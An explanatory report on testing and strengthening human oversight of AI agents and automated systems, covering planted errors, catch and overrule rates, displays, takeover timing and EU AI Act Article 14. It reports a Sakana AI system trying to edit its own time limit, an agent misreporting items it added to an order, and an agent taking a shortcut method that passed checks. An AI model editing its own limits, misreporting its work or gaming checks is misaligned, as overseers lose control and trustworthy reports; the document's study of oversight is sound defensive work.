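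The most direct test uses *planted errors*, known mistakes put into a machine's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Gan and Gan recommend planting them in cases that are otherwise verified and new to the reviewers. The organisation should plant the kinds of error it most needs to catch, because the result applies only to those kinds.

Suppose a hospital plants 40 wrong doses among a prescribing system's recommendations and its pharmacists catch 30, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so the pharmacists could be missing anywhere from one error in seven to two in five. If they caught 300 of 400, the interval would narrow to 71% to 79%. The uncertainty is larger than these intervals show if a few pharmacists did most of the reviewing, because one person's results tend to be similar.

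A pharmacist who rejects everything will catch all 40 errors, so the hospital must also count how many correct recommendations its staff reject. Gan and Gan calculate that testing people on 100 cases with errors and 100 without estimates *d′*, a measure of how well they tell the two apart, with a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 correct cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the correct cases.

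The catch rate also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such faults (39%). The rate was 8% on one task and 75% on another, so a manager could change a test's result greatly by choosing different errors. Two tests are comparable only if their errors are about equally hard to spot.

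Some planted errors should be omissions, such as a missing warning about a drug interaction. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. The test did not involve human reviewers, but the mammography readers described earlier also did badly when their AI system left something out.

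Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of common errors than of rare ones. If the hospital hides its 40 errors among 400 recommendations, at least 10% will be wrong, and the pharmacists may catch a larger share of them than they would in ordinary work. If it plants one error per 100 recommendations, the test needs 4,000 recommendations, or 20 working days at 200 a day.

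Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that operators miss before anybody acts on them. With an AI agent, a safer method is to show a dangerous command in the approval prompt and make sure approving it runs nothing.

### Review times and overrule rates

Organisations can get two easier measures from their existing records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people spend longer on more complex work. If a team takes four minutes to review a 50-line change and five minutes to review a 500-line one, it probably isn't reading most of the larger change.

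In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But people who caught a fault also had to fix it, which accounts for some of the extra time. Requiring every review to last ten minutes might therefore achieve little.

Counting keystrokes would be worse, because people who caught the fault spent more of their time without typing (62%) than those who missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Cursor movement, eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate the two groups. Asking reviewers how sure they are does not help much either, since people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the fault.

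The other measure that is easy to collect is the *overrule rate*, the share of the machine's outputs that people reject or change. A falling rate may mean that people have stopped checking or that the machine has improved. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers catch 75% of its errors and wrongly reject 5% of its correct outputs. They overrule it in 12% of cases. The table shows two changes that would each reduce this rate to 7.8%.

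| | Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Overrule rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 75% | 12% |
| The machine improves | 4% | 75% | 7.8% |
| The reviewers get worse | 10% | 33% | 7.8% |

Planted errors can tell these two apart, because the catch rate falls only in the last row.

People may also notice an error without overruling the tool, and the overrule rate doesn't count those cases. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell the two apart. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). The revisions alone would have given little sign that the experts had noticed any errors.

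A high approval rate is equally hard to interpret. *Waypoint* describes a system called HULA, in which engineers must approve an AI agent's plan before the agent writes code. Engineers approved 82% of plans, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully they read them.

### Gaming and surveillance

People change their behaviour when a measure affects their pay or reputation. Reviewers judged by their catch rate can reject more work, good and bad alike, or warn one another about planted errors. If their employer tracks review time, they can leave a window open while doing something else, and if it tracks overrules, they can object to trivial details. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this and point out that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, because an employer can later use the data to assess individual staff.

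An employer can reduce both problems by telling staff that it will plant errors but not when, reporting results by team, and agreeing in advance not to use them for discipline or pay. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. These responses make sense if reviewers miss errors because they are tired or out of practice, but not if the machine's display never showed them the error.

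### Finding the fault

To tell these causes apart, the organisation can test the same people on similar errors under different conditions.

| Test result | Likely fault | Repairs to try |
|---|---|---|
| People catch the error when given the machine's full record, but miss it on the normal display | Hidden state | Better displays, previews, obvious failure |
| People catch the error working alone, but miss it after seeing the machine's answer | Uncritical acceptance | Judging first, fewer approvals |
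| People notice the error but act too late | Slow takeover | Earlier alarms, pauses, safe shutdown |
| People miss the error even when working alone with full information | Lost or missing skill | Scheduled unaided work, training |

Testing an automated checker by itself can also show whether reviewers improve on it. Suppose that, at the same false-alarm rate of 5%, people alone catch 50% of errors and the checker alone catches 80%. If the two use independent evidence and people combine it well, Gan and Gan's model predicts that together they will catch about 91%. If together they catch only 80%, the reviewers are adding nothing, perhaps because they defer to the checker or because both rely on the same evidence.

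### Displays and previews

If the machine's state is hidden, the natural repair is to show it. In *Making your Automation a Better Team Player*, a talk for engineers who keep websites running, Nolan (2023) recommends displaying what the automation has done and what it will do next, along with every setting, and letting operators suspend or cancel it. Terraform, a program that sets up servers and networks from a written description, can do part of this by listing its planned changes before making them. But a preview helps only if it includes the information operators need. Nolan quotes an engineer at Slack who blamed Terraform for hiding a critical warning when the team tried to turn off a security feature.

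Wu and colleagues suggest that coding agents should show, before acting, which files and other resources an action will affect. They expect this to lead to closer review and better decisions, but they present this expectation as a hypothesis for others to test.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a related repair in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with disappointing results. They redesigned the record that an AI agent leaves after searching the web to answer a question. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence for it. Twelve employees of a technology company judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

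| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came from rejecting fewer right answers. They also worked faster with it and liked its links to the evidence, but they were more confident when they were wrong. With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, and a larger study might find a real improvement.

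Making failures obvious seems to work better. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily saw that the code was faulty when the automatic checks failed. An organisation can turn a known silent fault into a failed check, as AWS did with its minimum server capacity. Someone has to write and maintain each check, and it covers only the fault it was written for.

An obvious failure does not keep people alert for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

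### Why explanations often fail to improve checking

An explanation usually comes from the same process as the answer, so it can contain the same mistake. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the new display marked a requirement as met if the agent had wrongly recorded meeting it. In an earlier study by the same team, an agent reported adding three items to a food order, and the user believed it even though the browser showed only two.

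A sensible method can also make a wrong result more convincing. In another of their studies, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart, the design that most emphasized the process. They also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One participant said the citations led them only to sources the agent had chosen, so they could not tell whether better ones existed.

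Full explanations take a long time to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. A shorter explanation may leave out the step that went wrong.

Nolan adds that specific recommendations tend to make people worse at thinking of other possibilities. When an alert names a cause, the engineer may stop looking for others. A better alert would list the cause as one that has produced the problem before and describe how to check for it. The engineer could then test for that cause without assuming the machine is right.

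### Judging first, and approving less often

Reviewers who accept a machine's answers too readily can record their own judgement before they see its answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. This practice also leaves a record that others can study later.

The experts in *EduPanel* made their own ratings before seeing the AI's. Where the AI was wrong, they changed only 21% of their ratings, so its errors could have misled them in at most about a fifth of those cases. The study doesn't show how much making a first judgement helps, because it had no comparison group of experts who saw the AI's rating before making their own.

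Making a full judgement before seeing the machine's output uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, and people may dislike doing it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to discourage overreliance. For routine work, a prediction may be enough. Before opening an agent's change to the billing program, a programmer could write down which files it should have edited and what fee one late-paying customer should now pay. At one minute per change, this would take 20 minutes a day for 20 changes.

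Showing people their own results may help too. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks. They then saw how their code had performed, and fixed 51% in the next three, while their confidence hardly changed. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Asking for fewer approvals lets people spend longer on each one. A developer who gives 10 seconds to each of 200 prompts a day spends about 33 minutes approving commands. In that time, they could give more than three minutes to each of ten important decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Fatigue may also be why testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. If fatigue explains the whole drop, asking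 less often could roughly triple the catch rate, but only to about 17%.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting low-risk actions through, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. Mitchell and colleagues would also have the agent finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit. Reviewing changes together suits edits to a separate copy of a program, but it would be a mistake for irreversible actions because the reviewer would see them too late.

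Watching an agent continuously may not make up for careless approvals. Wu and colleagues also offer an untested hypothesis that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely. These developers might expect to catch any problem as it happens.

### Faster takeovers and safe stops

When people notice a failure but act too late, calculating the takeover time shows whether they need an earlier alarm, a pause or an automatic shutdown.

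In Cicchino's study of car crashes, adding automatic braking to a collision warning nearly doubled the reduction in crashes, though it also caused some unnecessary braking. That result does not carry over to an aircraft or an AI agent, where the safe action is less obvious, but it is a reason to consider an automatic response before adding another alarm.

An AI agent's limit should be set where the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe a system from the company Sakana AI that was meant to do scientific research by itself. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. A limit set in the operating system or by the hosting company would have been harder to get around.

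Passi and Singh also point out that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. An organisation should therefore test the whole takeover, without warning the operator, and time it until the operator has chosen the right action. Timing only the button press would leave out working out what the agent has done and deciding how to respond, which often takes longest.

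### Scheduled unaided work

If people miss errors even when they work alone, changing the display will not help much. They need practice without the machine. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Gan and Gan would adapt the rules used for reactor operators, requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must be able to catch rather than on hours.

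In the hospital study of infusions, 67% of the staff with the most recent practice made an error, compared with 96% of those with none. This is a rough guide to the benefit of practice, because the researchers did not assign people to practise and other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Two hours a week of unaided work takes up 5% of a 40-hour week, and people may make errors while practising on real cases.

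Practice takes time to work, but an organisation whose checker has just failed can immediately start rejecting more doubtful cases. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, people with the same skill caught 21.5% of errors when they wrongly rejected 5% of good work, and 50.6% when they wrongly rejected 20%. That is four times as many needless rejections, which may be acceptable for a few days.

### Measuring again

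After a repair, the organisation should repeat the test with new errors of similar difficulty. If the hospital's pharmacists now catch 36 of 40 errors instead of 30, the rise from 75% to 90% could still be due to chance. The hospital would need about 100 errors in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. It should also count false alarms and time the reviews again, because a repair that doubles review time may not last.

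If possible, half the reviewers should start with the new arrangement while the others keep the old one. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether the repair or practice caused any change in the results. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most studies of how people oversee AI use artificial checking tasks, so an organisation's test on its own work may be better evidence than a published effect size.

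### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who rely on an agent get less practice at the work and pay less attention to it, which makes them worse at judging what the agent does. They suggest that if a company treats a tired user's approval as evidence of good work and trains its models on that approval, the models may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat the needs of the human overseer as seriously as the agent's abilities.

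The paper answers three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and asks the person to authorise each step. It also cites users' own accounts of declining attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

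Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people still need the skill and attention to use them. They add that no display can remove the fatigue of a long session or give an unqualified reviewer the right expertise. The experiment with the redesigned display supports their reply, but the evidence is limited because it included only 12 people.

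The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with people's intentions that nobody will need to oversee them. The reply is that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Training on users' ratings may not produce such agents, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

Their central claim of a feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence does not demonstrate it. Self-reports and brain measurements do not show whether someone has become worse at catching an agent's errors, and the experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after using AI.

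In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so for clearly dangerous commands, an organisation may gain more by improving the automated check than by trying to keep people alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for matters that need no judgement. People would then have more time for questions such as whether the agent is doing the right task.

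### What scientists found when they checked an agent's method

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then for the group. It didn't, but its final numbers were close enough to the right ones to pass.

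When the researchers looked at the tool's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average. For example, if three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, the middle fly matches the average of 10. With other flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer. A reviewer who checks only results would approve this work, so some planted errors should be wrong methods that give right answers.

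In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher checked a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. Checking the graph is much quicker than reading the agent's full record, and it uses knowledge of flies that does not come from the agent.

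But the graph could not reveal every fault. Some programming languages start counting at 0 and others at 1, so an agent that confuses the two when numbering video frames can attach every label to the wrong frame. The graph will still look right, so a reviewer needs a separate check, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

The scientists also disagreed about how much of the method to give the agent in advance. The agent did slightly better with detailed instructions in one small experiment, but it processed more text and so cost more to run. Detailed instructions also made the test less informative, because the scientists had already done much of the thinking.

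Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to understand the agent, see what it is doing, control what it can do and step in on time. They find that developers concentrate on ways to step in, often an approval prompt or a stop button, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Users may then become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. To avoid this, Passi and Singh recommend that employers give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent, and that they secure access to the vendor's records before anything goes wrong.

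The evidence comes largely from one laboratory, whose scientists mostly examined the agents' work after it was finished. It shows how an agent's work can go wrong unnoticed, but not how often this happens or how well the recommendations work.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into law for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

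- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

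Gan and Gan note that a separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a catch rate or a number of practice hours. A company could train its reviewers to recognise automation bias and still not know whether they catch 40% of errors or 90%, so it would have to measure the rate itself.

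In 2026 the European Union adopted a regulation that delayed these requirements but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. *AI Act Documents* gives the new dates.

| High-risk AI system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Used for a listed purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
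| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| Intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if its design has not changed |

Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in aircraft or, since the amendment, in industrial machinery, which have their own safety laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules. It can also limit Article 14 for some other products if existing law protects people at least as well, and has until August 2027 to specify which products. An agent that edits a billing program would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not normally apply to it either.

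Companies also lack most of the technical standards meant to help them comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They published one standard in October 2026, on how developers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.
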